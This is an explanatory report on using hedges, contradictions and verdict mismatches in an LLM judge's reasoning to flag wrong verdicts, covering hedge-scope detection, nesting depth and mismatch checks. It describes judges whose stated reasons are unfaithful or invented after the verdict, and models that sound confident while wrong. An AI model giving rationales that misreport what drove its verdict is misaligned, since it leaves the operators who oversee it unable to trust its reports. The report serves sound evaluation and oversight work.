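# Hedging in a model judge's reasoning as a sign of a wrong verdict

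## What a model judge does and what its reasoning shows

A model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to grade, compare or label text. Its final output, the verdict, is a score, a label, or a choice between two answers. Developers use judges to rank competing models, to supply feedback for training new ones, and to pick the best of several outputs. Much of their appeal is their low cost. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts 19,500 judgements at under $7 and about an hour of computing, and estimates that human experts would need roughly $82,000 and 100 days for the same work.

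At that volume nobody checks every verdict. But most judges also write out their reasons, which often contain hedges such as "might" or "it seems", sometimes several together, and occasionally contradict each other. People who run a judge want to know whether such passages signal a wrong verdict. The answer depends a good deal on what kind of verdict the judge gives and which text the reasons come from.

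### Scoring, choosing and labelling

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test set for judges of computer code, writes the operation as

$$J \leftarrow LLM(p \oplus r \oplus q)$$

where $p$ is the original task, $r$ the response or responses under evaluation, $q$ the instruction to act as a judge, and $\oplus$ joins them into one prompt. $J$ is the verdict.

When $r$ is a single answer, the judge scores it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark essays from the Thai bar exam. In one essay, the candidate reached the right conclusions without citing Section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6, on the ground that the essay contained the good-faith reasoning despite the missing citation. Of the two human examiners, one faulted the omission and the other accepted the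 provision as implicit.

When $r$ holds two answers, the judge chooses between them. Feng and colleagues gave the judge a question with two candidate answers, and it returned 1, −1 or 0 for a win, a loss or a tie. They showed it every pair in both orders because many judges favour the answer in a particular position. Llama3-8B-Instruct's two verdicts were inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's on 25.3%.

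A judge can also apply a label from a fixed set. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models label a passage's relevance to a search query on a scale from 0 ("Non-relevant") to 3 ("Perfectly relevant"). The study compared each label with a human's.

Scoring answers and comparing them directly can give conflicting results, even with the same judge and the same answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons on 23.32% of pairs. The paper attributes much of this to the coarse five-point scale, which gives answers of different quality the same score. So a finding about hedges in one kind of judging may not hold in the other. Doubt can also matter less in a comparison, where only the difference between the answers counts. A judge that is equally unsure of a fact in each answer may still choose reliably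 between them, but the same doubt would directly affect the score it gave either one.

### Which text the reasons come from

Some judges give a verdict without any reasons. The scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, ends with an instruction to return a single integer "with no explanation". When a judge does give reasons, they come in two forms. A reasoning trace is the text the model produces while working towards its verdict, and it often runs to thousands of words. A rationale is a short justification in the answer itself, just before or after the verdict. This report uses "stated reasoning" to mean either form.

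A few providers return the full reasoning trace. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation describes a field for it, separate from the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, to return the raw trace by default, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer it for now. With a full trace, a reader can count hedges as the model wrote them and see where a doubt arose and whether it went away. Everything in the trace came before the verdict, so it could have influenced it, but it may not have.

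The largest commercial services show at most a summary of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, the visible text is always a summary written by a different model, and the newest models leave the field empty unless the developer asks for it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), in a survey of providers from March 2026, lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning to developers, but Anthropic's page is the better authority. Google's *Gemini thinking* page also offers "thought summaries", and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide offers a summary on request. In the guide's example, the model is asked for the capital of France, and the summary includes the comment "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". A program that counts hedges would count that "might", although it concerns the style of the reply and the model showed no doubt about the answer.

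A summariser can also change how sure a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences and checked whether each paraphrase expressed the same certainty as its source. For scientific findings, the certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty than to lower it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models' summaries were about twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. Models can also add hedges that the source lacks, so *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark on clinical text, counts lost and added hedges separately. None of these studies looked at summaries of reasoning traces. If the summarisers used for traces behave like the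 models in these studies, a summary without hedges is weak evidence that the trace was confident, and hedge counts from summaries and raw traces are not directly comparable.

A developer also can't rely on asking the model for its hidden reasoning. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, so in practice the developer has only the rationale to examine.

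**Rationales before the verdict.** A language model normally writes from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Reasons that come first can therefore shape the verdict. Belem and colleagues relied on this in their judge, which had to work through the signs of certainty in each text before choosing the more certain one. But the verdict may not depend on the stated reasons. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) asked three models to check facts in both orders, and accuracy changed little. LLaMA 3.1 scored 72.5% with the justification first and 69.7% with the verdict first, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% and 89.5%, and LLaDA-8B scored 89.0% and 86.2%. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in a whole text over repeated passes instead of writing left to right, and it settled the verdict in the first few passes even when the justification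 came first in the text. Some designs try to enforce the order. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes that the judge first collect notes with quotations from the source, that the system then lock the notes, and that the judge score from them alone.

In a model that writes left to right, a rationale written after the verdict cannot have shaped it. The rationale may still restate hidden reasoning that did, or reflect the model's state when it chose. It may also contradict the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told small judges to reply with exactly one character, then let them keep writing. Among replies that opened with a letter, Qwen3-4B went on to argue for the other answer in 15 of 271, Phi-3.5-mini in 14 of 257, Qwen3-8B in 8 of 285, and Llama-3.1-8B in none of 300. For such replies, software that records the opening letter will log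 the opposite verdict from software that records the conclusion, so whoever runs the judge has to decide which one counts before checking whether the reasons disagree with the verdict.

### An invented judgement and the terms it illustrates

The following judgement is made up, and short enough to keep in mind. A judge compares two answers to a question about a date:

> Answer A gives 1912, which might possibly be wrong. Answer B gives 1914, which seems correct. B is therefore more accurate. Verdict: A.

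A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. Here "might", "possibly" and "seems" are hedges. A hedge is nested when it falls within the scope of another hedge on the same claim. "Possibly" is nested inside "might", and both weaken the claim that 1912 is wrong. "Seems" is not nested because it applies to a different claim.

All three hedges concern the dates, while the judge states its choice between A and B flatly ("B is therefore more accurate"). Its doubt about 1912 is part of the case for B. This is very common in judging, because the judge is reasoning about the content of the text it evaluates, so a hedge in its reasons is not necessarily a hedge about its verdict.

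A contradiction is a pair of claims in the stated reasoning that cannot both be true, with neither withdrawn. The three sentences of the invented judgement agree with one another, so it has no contradiction. Adding "Answer A is more accurate" would create one. If the judge instead added "On reflection that is mistaken, and A is more accurate", that would be a reversal, in which the model explicitly withdraws an earlier claim and replaces it. Reversals can be corrections, but a tool that only looks for clashing sentences will count them as contradictions.

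The judgement does have a verdict mismatch, which means that the verdict contradicts the stated reasoning. The reasons support B, but the verdict is A. The mismatch alone does not make the verdict wrong. If the event took place in 1912, the judge has given the right verdict with bad reasons.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reports what actually produced the verdict. Faithful reasoning can still be incorrect, and the instructions for auditors in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a faithfulness benchmark, allow for reasoning that is flawed but genuine. Mentioning the right things is also not enough to make reasoning faithful. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined rationales from judges that compared answers with and without citations, and found that even rationales for ties could mention the citations. The study interprets this as the judge registering the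 citations without basing its verdict on them, and it treats rationales only as supporting evidence.

Diagnostic value is how well a signal separates wrong verdicts from right ones, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, makes up reasons about dates afterwards, and writes "might" more often when it is wrong. Its hedges help identify wrong verdicts even though its stated reasons are unfaithful. Conversely, a faithful trace can report a confident mistake and give no warning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness and uncertainty separately, for answers that models reached through written steps rather than for judges' verdicts. It measured uncertainty as entropy, which is how widely the model's probability spreads over the possible outputs. Answers that depended more on steps outside their proper logical support tended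 to be more uncertain, with correlations from 0.483 to 0.883. This relation weakened and sometimes changed sign for steps far from the final answer. Unfaithful text may thus accompany the uncertainty that an operator wants to detect, so proof that a judge's reasons are unfaithful does not settle whether its hedges are worth counting.

### Why hedges might track error, and why they might not

One reason to expect hedging to signal a wrong verdict is that a model may have information about its own uncertainty and express some of it in its text. It does seem to have the information. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) followed the uncertainty of each token through whole traces in mathematics and logic, and found that this profile strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct. The profiles for right and wrong answers overlapped, but their averages differed in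 places. The study doesn't show that the text expresses this uncertainty, because it measured token probabilities rather than wording, and a model that gives two dates similar probabilities can still write either one without a "perhaps".

Hedging could also be linked to wrong verdicts without any self-knowledge in the judge, because hard cases may produce both. Hard cases do make judges less consistent. When Feng and colleagues replaced answers from six models of varied strength with six answers from a single model, inconsistency rose by about 200%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts after a swap rose from 7.2% to 25.0%. Human annotators also slowed down, from 7.3 to 10.4 minutes per comparison. Inconsistency is not the same as error, though two incompatible verdicts on one pair cannot both be right. Villuri and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Their Qwen3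 judges sometimes began to write prose instead of the single letter the prompt demanded, which is a visible form of hesitation, though not hedging, and on those pairs their accuracy was near chance.

If hedges only reflect how hard a case is, they can still help someone choose which cases to review. But they will add little to a direct measure of difficulty, and they will not show which of two equally hard cases is more likely to have a wrong verdict.

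However, hedging may be a style that the model has learned. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Ulmer and colleagues found that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness and hedge little. It also reports that Eikema and colleagues found models' hedging vocabulary inconsistent, and used further training to match it more closely to the models' actual uncertainty. If training can change hedging that much, the number of hedges depends partly on how a developer trained the judge, and the same number may mean different things in two judges. If a judge writes "it seems" in every rationale, the phrase can't help a reader tell its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

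A model can also be wrong without showing any doubt. The same review cites Harsha and colleagues, who found that models asked about their confidence in their explanations reported 94% on average, whatever the quality of the explanation. The bar exam essay is a small example from judging. In translation, the three models' justifications for their marks contain no hedges, yet 5.5 and 6 cannot both be the correct mark. Counting hedges will miss such errors, and only a test against known answers can establish how common they are for a given judge.

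## Counting hedges and measuring how they nest

To test hedges against known answers, a program must first turn each judge's prose into numbers. The simplest measure is the hedging rate, the share of sentences in the stated reasoning that contain at least one hedge. The program splits the text into sentences, searches them for words on a hedge list, discards matches that express no doubt, works out how much of the sentence each remaining hedge covers, and computes the scores. Small choices in these steps can change the scores a lot.

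### Splitting the text and matching a list

The number of sentences is the denominator of the hedging rate, so the way the text is split affects the rate. Judges write bullet points, paste in code and give marks such as 5.5, and a program that splits the text at every full stop will miscount. Even with biology articles, Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, corrected the automatic splitting by hand. It is also better to leave the verdict line out of the count. In the invented judgement about 1912 and 1914, two of the three sentences of reasons contain a hedge. If the program also counts "Verdict: A." as a sentence, the hedging rate falls from two thirds to a half, although the judge's doubts are the same.

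The shared task was a public competition in which research teams built programs to find hedges in biology articles and in Wikipedia. The organisers sorted the hedges in the biology articles into auxiliaries ("may", "might", "could"), verbs ("suggest", "seem", "appear"), adjectives and adverbs ("likely", "possible", "unsure"), and conjunctions, chiefly "or". Most of these categories suit a judge's reasoning, but "or" does not, because a judge comparing two answers will write "A or B" without expressing doubt. The Wikipedia list is even less suitable because it covers what the encyclopedia's editors call weasel words, including "clearly", "best" and "most", and stating a firm preference requires such words.

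A list of hedges also needs whole phrases. In an example from Farkas and colleagues, "raises the question of" means roughly "suggests", although neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt alone. Models have their own common phrases, so the list should draw on a sample of the judge's output. To study how models express uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025) collected markers from earlier work, used chat assistants to extend the list, and had a linguist check it.

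One marker on a list can contain another. "Almost certain" and "uncertain" both contain "certain", and "impossible" contains "possible", so a naive search will count "uncertain" as confidence and "impossible" as doubt. Ulmer and colleagues subtracted the cases in which one marker appeared inside another. A program can get the same effect by matching the longest markers first and not searching those words again.

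### Discarding matches that express no doubt

Many words on a hedge list have other uses. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), a collection of biomedical sentences with every hedge marked, gives the example of larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings. A judge uses the word the same way when it writes that a date appears in the second paragraph. "May" can give permission, as in "candidates may answer in either language". If the program converts the text to lower case first, it will also match the month of May. "Should" is on the shared task's list, but a judge that writes "the essay should cite Section 1023/1" is stating a requirement.

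Negation can make a count of hedge words too high or too low. "It is not possible that both dates are right" contains "possible" but expresses no doubt, while "not certain" is a hedge made from a word of confidence. Vincze and colleagues mark "cannot be excluded" as a hedge despite its negative form, and they leave "not always" unmarked because it means "sometimes". In "did not seem to involve another factor", they mark both the negation and the hedge, since the writer is tentatively denying something. Ulmer and colleagues listed negated forms and subtracted them from their counts.

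Some hedges in a judge's reasoning come from the answer it is evaluating. If a judge writes that Answer A gives the date as "probably 1912", the "probably" is a quotation. A program can skip text in quotation marks and any long run of words that also appears in the answer. It can't easily catch a paraphrase such as "according to Answer A, the year was probably 1912", so a person or a model has to read the sentence to tell whether the doubt is the judge's or the answer's.

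Even after careful filtering, many of the matched markers may not express doubt. Ulmer and colleagues classified the markers in four datasets used to train chat models as strengthening a claim, weakening it, or neutral or ambiguous. In three of the datasets, most markers were neutral or ambiguous. Anyone running a judge should therefore read a sample of the matches to see how many express doubt before drawing conclusions from the total.

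### Finding what each hedge covers

A judge may be sure of one part of a sentence and unsure of another, as in "B has the right year, although it might be wrong about the month". A hedge's scope is the part of the sentence it affects. In BioScope, two linguists independently marked the hedges and their scopes in radiology reports and biology papers, and a third settled their disagreements. For each hedge, the linguists marked the smallest unit that expressed the doubt, and then marked its scope as the largest grammatical unit it could affect.

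Their rules depend on the type of word:

- An auxiliary or verb usually covers everything from itself to the end of its clause.
- An adjective before a noun covers the noun phrase, as in "possible pyelonephritis" (a kidney infection). An adjective after "is" covers the whole sentence.
- An adverb that comments on a whole sentence covers all of it. Other adverbs usually cover the words up to the end of the clause.
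- "Seem" and similar verbs also cover their subject, so that "the treatment seems to be successful" gets the same scope as "it seems that the treatment is successful".

In the invented judgement, "might" covers "might possibly be wrong", "possibly" covers "possibly be wrong", and "seems" covers "which seems correct". The sentence that compares the answers has no hedge, so the hedging rate is two thirds for all the reasons and zero for the comparison. An operator who wants to know whether the judge doubted its choice should also record the rate for the comparison.

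Scopes are sometimes ambiguous even to linguists. "Mild viral or reactive airways disease" could mean that the disease is mild in either case, or only if it is viral. Vincze and colleagues chose the wider scope in such cases. This convention is reasonable for extracting only the certain facts from a medical report, but wider scopes overlap more often, so it also makes more hedges look nested.

### Measuring nesting depth

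Nesting depth is the number of hedges that cover the same words. Let $H$ be the set of hedges in a sentence and $S(h)$ the words in the scope of hedge $h$, including the hedge itself. The depth at word $w$ is

$$d(w) = |\{h \in H : w \in S(h)\}|$$

and the depth of the sentence is the largest value that $d(w)$ takes in it. In the invented judgement, $d$ is 2 at "wrong", because both "might" and "possibly" cover it, and 1 at "correct". It is 0 throughout the last sentence. The full scores are 3 hedges in 21 words (about 14 per 100 words), a hedging rate of two thirds, and a greatest depth of 2.

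For comparison, 790 of the 5,003 sentences in the shared task's biology test set, or about 16%, contained a hedge. Two thirds is much higher, but a three-sentence rationale can only have a rate of 0, one third, two thirds or 1. Because a single sentence can change a short rationale's rate this much, an operator should not read much into the rate from one short rationale.

A depth of 2 can reflect a single doubt. Most readers take "1912 might possibly be wrong" to mean much the same as "1912 might be wrong", perhaps a little more tentatively. Linguists call this modal concord, in which two words with similar meanings jointly express one possibility, much as the two negatives in "I didn't see nothing" express one negation in some dialects. The literal reading, that it is possible that an error is possible, would be an odd thing to mean.

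In "it seems likely that it may be wrong", one hedge is nested inside another, because "seems likely" qualifies "it may be wrong", which is already hedged. Deleting a word shows how this differs from "might possibly be wrong". Removing "possibly" from that phrase hardly changes its meaning, but removing "may" from the longer sentence gives "it seems likely that it is wrong", which is a much stronger claim.

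Other combinations are harder to decide. In "may indicate early reactive airways disease", Vincze and colleagues mark "may" and "indicate" separately, one inside the other, because each can express doubt on its own. A reader could take the phrase as expressing one doubt about the diagnosis, or two doubts, one about whether the finding is a sign of the disease and one about whether the sign is reliable.

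A workable rule for concord is to count clauses instead of words. If $c(h)$ is the clause that contains hedge $h$, the adjusted depth at word $w$ is

$$d_c(w) = |\{c(h) : h \in H,\ w \in S(h)\}|$$

so that several hedges in one clause count once wherever they cover the same word.

| Text | Hedges | Greatest depth | Adjusted for concord |
|---|---|---|---|
| "which seems correct" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "might possibly be wrong" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
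| "might be chronic and may represent reactive airways disease" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "it seems likely that it may be wrong" | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The third example, adapted from BioScope, has two hedges side by side on separate claims, so neither is nested. The rule is crude because it counts "perhaps A is likely to be wrong" as one doubt, although "perhaps" and "likely" differ in strength and both affect the meaning. Recording both depths takes no extra effort and makes it possible to test later which is more useful.

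Multiplying a figure for each layer would not give a reliable probability. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The direction of the doubt also matters. If "possibly" did add a second doubt in the invented judgement, that doubt would favour Answer A, which the judge chose.

### What each method costs and where it fails

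A word list is fast, gives the same result each time, and shows why a sentence matched. But it produces the false matches described above and can't identify which part of a sentence a hedge applies to. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used a word list on answers from Llama 2, a 2023 model family. In question answering, the number of hedge words barely separated wrong answers from right ones. The average AUROC was 0.53, meaning a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher count than a randomly chosen right one only slightly more often than chance. The count was better at detecting unanswerable questions, identifying about half of them. A raw count also rises with the length of the text, so it may partly have measured how long the answers were. Dividing by the number of sentences or words avoids that.

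Hedge counts also depend on the prompt. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions and varied the role each model played. In roles with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen answering a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, in words, numbers or both. A judge prompted to act as a junior examiner might hedge more than one prompted to act as a senior examiner, even on identical essays. An operator who rewrites the prompt therefore has to measure the judge's usual hedging rate again.

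**Trained scope detectors** learn from sentences that people have marked, and predict both the hedges and their scopes. Some earlier systems labelled each word in sequence, and others applied rules to the grammatical structure. Marking the sentences takes the most work, but the shared task's 14,541 biology training sentences are already marked and free to use. According to the University of Szeged's *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* page, 23 teams took part; 22 submitted results for finding biology sentences that contained a hedge, and 13 for finding scopes.

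The competition gave credit only when a program found the exact hedge and both ends of its scope, so including a stray citation in brackets counted as a complete miss. Farkas and colleagues acknowledged that this was harsh. The strictness matters little for nesting depth, because a misplaced boundary rarely changes which claim a hedge covers, so a detector may be more useful here than its score suggests. The change of subject is a more serious problem, because a detector trained on biology articles has learned that "or" is a hedge and has seen few phrases like "I'm not sure". Before relying on a detector, an operator should mark the hedges and their scopes in a few hundred sentences of the judge's own output and check how often the detector agrees.

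**Decisiveness ratings.** A second language model can read the text and rate how firmly it makes a claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the decisiveness of a claim $A$ in a response $R$ to a question $Q$ as

$$\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

where the probability is the one that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. To check their rating model, Gemini Ultra, they rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely" and compared its ratings with a survey of how people understand those phrases. The two generally agreed.

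This method handles negation, permission and unfamiliar phrases without a list of hedges. It can also rate one chosen claim, such as "B is more accurate", and ignore doubts about the dates. But the answers in that check were short and usually made a single claim. In a longer rationale, the rating model first has to find the claim that amounts to the verdict.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared the method with cheaper ones. They collected sentences in which models answered factual questions with varying confidence, and had people rate how confident each sentence sounded from 0 to 100. They measured how far each method's ratings were from the human averages. The costs and times in the table are their estimates for one pass over a set of short factual questions. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error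 they reported.

| Method | Typical error (points) | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a decisiveness prompt like Yona and colleagues' | 16.7 | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
| GPT-5 asked directly for a confidence score | 13.5 | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7.1 | near zero | 1.32 seconds |

The small model may have less of an advantage on a judge's reasons. Its training and test sentences were different but came from the same collection, and they answered factual questions rather than arguing about the merits of a text. The researchers also discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 human ratings, largely because they fell too far from the average for their level of confidence. The remaining ratings agree more closely than readers' ratings normally would, so the errors in the table are probably too low for all three methods.

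Rating models also score other faults as doubt. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, had one model rate the hedging in answers from 80 others on a multiple-choice exam. The rating model tended to give high uncertainty scores to answers that ignored the instructions or showed no sign of confidence either way. Many of those answers were wrong, so for small models, the ratings seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones unusually well. Malformed output from a judge is a useful warning, but the operator should record it separately from hedges.

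None of these studies shows whether nested hedges predict error better than single ones. Tomani and colleagues counted words without regard to scope, and the rating methods give each claim or answer a single score. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 publications on how models express uncertainty and concluded that work on verbal expressions treats the problem as one of single markers. These studies therefore give no reason to treat a nesting depth of 2 as a stronger warning than a plain "might".

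Testing the idea would take many verdicts, because nested hedges are uncommon. Farkas and colleagues counted 1,058 nested scopes in the shared task's biology data, or about one for every 18 sentences, including those created by "or". If a judge nested its hedges at the same rate, most three-sentence rationales would have no nested hedges.

### Hedges in the answers under evaluation

Hedges in the texts a judge reads can also affect its verdict directly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a test called EMBER to measure this. They took answers that people had marked as right or wrong and used GPT-4o to insert phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the content. Five judge models, all now old, then marked each answer against a reference answer.

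Most of the judges penalised hedges. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form and 47.8% of the same answers with hedges. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4-turbo instead accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones (88.5% against 86.5%). The penalty could also make a judge look more accurate. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2% when they contained hedges, because it rejected more of them. On a sample of 100 answers, human markers were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

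Direct comparisons gave similar results. When the right answer had a hedge and the wrong one did not, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, and GPT-4o's from 93.3% to 88.3%. In a separate comparison of whole models, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, this fell to 22.8%.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found that such results can depend on how the test is written. Their test, PolyJudge-Uncertain, covers English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a pilot with 80 items, their judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 95% of correct answers in assertive form and 60% in hedged form. They then found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so they rewrote their templates and built a full set of 5,120 items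 from 320 questions. On this set, the judge no longer penalized hedging, accepting 99.84% of the assertive correct answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones.

In direct comparisons between two correct answers that differed only in style, GPT-4o-mini chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties. But when a correct hedged answer was paired with a wrong assertive one, it chose the correct answer in 1,277 of 1,280 cases.

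The repaired templates do not explain the penalties in EMBER, because EMBER used only English. EMBER's hedges were also heavier, with some answers beginning "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", whereas PolyJudge-Uncertain used milder phrases such as "I think" and "probably". Datta and Baitalik tested a single judge on short factual answers, where a plain statement looks most like the reference, and they don't claim that the preference for assertive answers holds elsewhere. The two studies suggest that the penalty for a hedged answer depends on the judge, the wording and the kind of verdict, and that a preference for assertive answers is most likely to appear when the judge must choose between two otherwise equal answers.

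This is why the judge's own hedges need a separate count. Suppose a correct answer reads "I'm not sure, but the year was 1914", and the judge marks it wrong because "the answer seems unsure and may be a guess". Counting with a word list gives three hedges in that explanation. Over many such cases, hedging in the judge's reasons would appear to predict error, even if the hedges only reflected the tone of the answers and not doubt about the verdicts. To test for this, an operator can also count the hedges in each answer and check whether the judge's hedges still go with wrong verdicts when the answers contain none.

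## Finding contradictions, reversals and mismatched verdicts

Counting hedges will miss a judge that writes firmly but inconsistently. In a contradiction, the judge makes two incompatible claims and keeps both. In a reversal, it withdraws one of them. In a mismatched verdict, its reasoning supports a different verdict from the one it gives. A program has to tell these cases apart because they call for different responses.

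A keyword search can't do that. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues counted backtracking in mathematics and science traces by searching for ten words and phrases, including "but", "wait", "however", "not sure" and "hmm". The table applies their list to text that might appear in the invented judgement about 1912 and 1914.

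| Text | Keyword found | Event |
|---|---|---|
| "B is more accurate, but A is better written." | "but" | None |
| "Wait, is 1914 right? Yes, it is." | "wait" | None |
| "B is more accurate. A is more accurate." | None | Contradiction |
| "B is more accurate. On reflection that is mistaken, and A is more accurate." | None | Reversal |
| "B is more accurate. Verdict: A." | None | Verdict mismatch |

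The search matches the two harmless texts and misses all three events. Adding "on reflection" to the list would catch the reversal, but no list of phrases can find a contradiction or a mismatch, because finding either requires comparing what two statements mean.

### Detecting contradictions and reversals

To find contradictions, a program can break the reasons into claims and compare them in pairs:

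1. Rewrite each sentence as claims that make sense alone, so that "it is therefore better" becomes "Answer B is better than Answer A".
2. Record whose claim each one is. "Answer A gives 1912" and "Answer B gives 1914" only report the answers, so they do not conflict.
3. Group the claims by subject, and ask a language model whether both claims in each pair could be true.
4. Where they could not, look for a later sentence that withdraws one of them. If there is one, the event is a reversal. If not, it is a contradiction.

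Grouping saves a lot of work on long traces. Three claims make three pairs, but 300 claims make 44,850.

The rewriting must keep the hedges. "Answer A might be right" and "Answer A might be wrong" are compatible, but a program that drops "might" will report a contradiction. The rewriting must also keep suppositions, because a judge that writes "suppose 1912 is right" is only testing the date. It must keep the criterion for each comparison too, since one answer can be more accurate and the other clearer. For each contradiction that remains, the operator should record whether the verdict depends on either claim. A judge that spells a historian's name in two ways has contradicted itself, but this hardly matters if it chose between the answers based on their dates.

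Keywords are more useful for finding candidate reversals. A language model can then read the text around each match and quote the earlier claim, the words that withdraw it and the claim that replaces it. If it can't quote all three, the passage is not a reversal. "Wait, is 1914 right? Yes, it is" fails this test because the judge withdrew nothing. A program can also check that the quoted passages exist.

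A count of reversals leaves out most of what an operator needs, so it helps to also record how far through the trace each one occurs, whether the judge gives a reason for it, whether it changes which answer the judge prefers, and whether the judge later changes back.

### Two checks for a verdict mismatch

In one check, a second model reads the reasons and the verdict and labels the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. It is instructed not to judge the case itself. Without that instruction, it might flag verdicts that differ from its own, and its mistakes about the case would then look like mismatches. The "unclear" label is for reasons too vague or mixed to support either verdict.

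The other check hides the verdict. A person or a model reads only the reasons and says which verdict they lead to, and a program compares that answer with the recorded verdict. This takes more care to set up, but the reader cannot interpret an ambiguous passage to fit a verdict they haven't seen.

For the invented judgement, the reader would see the three sentences of reasons without the line "Verdict: A". The reader would infer B, and the check would report a mismatch because the recorded verdict is A. This inference is easy because the last sentence, "B is therefore more accurate", states the conclusion. A stricter version of the check removes that sentence too. The reader then has one date that might possibly be wrong and one that seems correct, and would still infer B, but with less confidence. If the reader inferred A from the stricter version, the judge's evidence would conflict with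 its stated conclusion.

Readers may also know the answer. Someone who remembers that the event happened in 1912 might answer A regardless of the written reasons, so the instructions should ask what the writer concluded, not what is true. They should also allow "cannot tell", or readers will guess when the reasons are vague, and some of those guesses will produce mismatches.

When the verdict is a score, a mismatch is a matter of degree. If a blinded reader predicts 6 and the judge gave 5.5, the difference means little. The operator can have several readers predict a score from the same reasoning, see how much their predictions usually differ, and flag only the verdicts that differ from the predictions by much more than that.

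### Errors in the record

Before asking why a judge contradicted its own reasons, an operator should check that it did, because the software that extracts the verdict from the reply can extract the wrong thing. A program that takes the first standalone "A" or "B" as the verdict will record A for the invented judgement, which begins "Answer A gives", even if the judge had ended with "Verdict: B". It would also record A for "A close call, but B is better".

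Swapped labels can also cause a mismatch between reasons and verdict when an operator shows each pair of answers in both orders, as Feng and colleagues did. In the swapped order, the judge's "B" is the answer that the operator's files call A. If the software converts the verdict back to the original labels but not the reasons, the log will contain reasons for B and a verdict of A, although the judge was consistent. Mismatches that occur almost entirely in swapped runs suggest this fault.

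If the software instead fails to convert the verdict, neither check will detect the error, because the reasons and the verdict agree with each other and both name the wrong answer. Scores have a similar problem when 1 is the best mark in one prompt and the worst in another. The operator should keep the judge's raw reply and the order of the answers in the prompt, so that someone can reconstruct what happened.

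### Whether to believe the verdict or the reasons

Once the operator has ruled out such errors, the text alone often can't show whether to believe the reasoning or the verdict. In the invented judgement, the judge may have reasoned well and then written the wrong letter, or it may have chosen A because of something it never mentioned. Looking up the year would settle this, and where a single fact decides the case, checking it is better than any rule about which part to trust.

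When checking every case is impractical, an operator can check a sample of mismatches, say 40, against known answers. If each comparison has one better answer and no ties, then in a genuine mismatch either the verdict or the reasons are right, but not both, so the operator can count how often each was right. If the reasons were right in 30 of the 40, it makes sense to prefer the reasons over the verdict for that judge on similar cases. If the split is near even, neither deserves more trust, and someone should look at each mismatched case again.

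The order of the verdict and explanation also matters. When the verdict comes first, the judge may detect a problem only while writing the explanation, which is a reason to take the explanation seriously. But it may also invent faults because the prompt requires an explanation, and a large study of code review suggests that this happens often.

### Mismatches in code review

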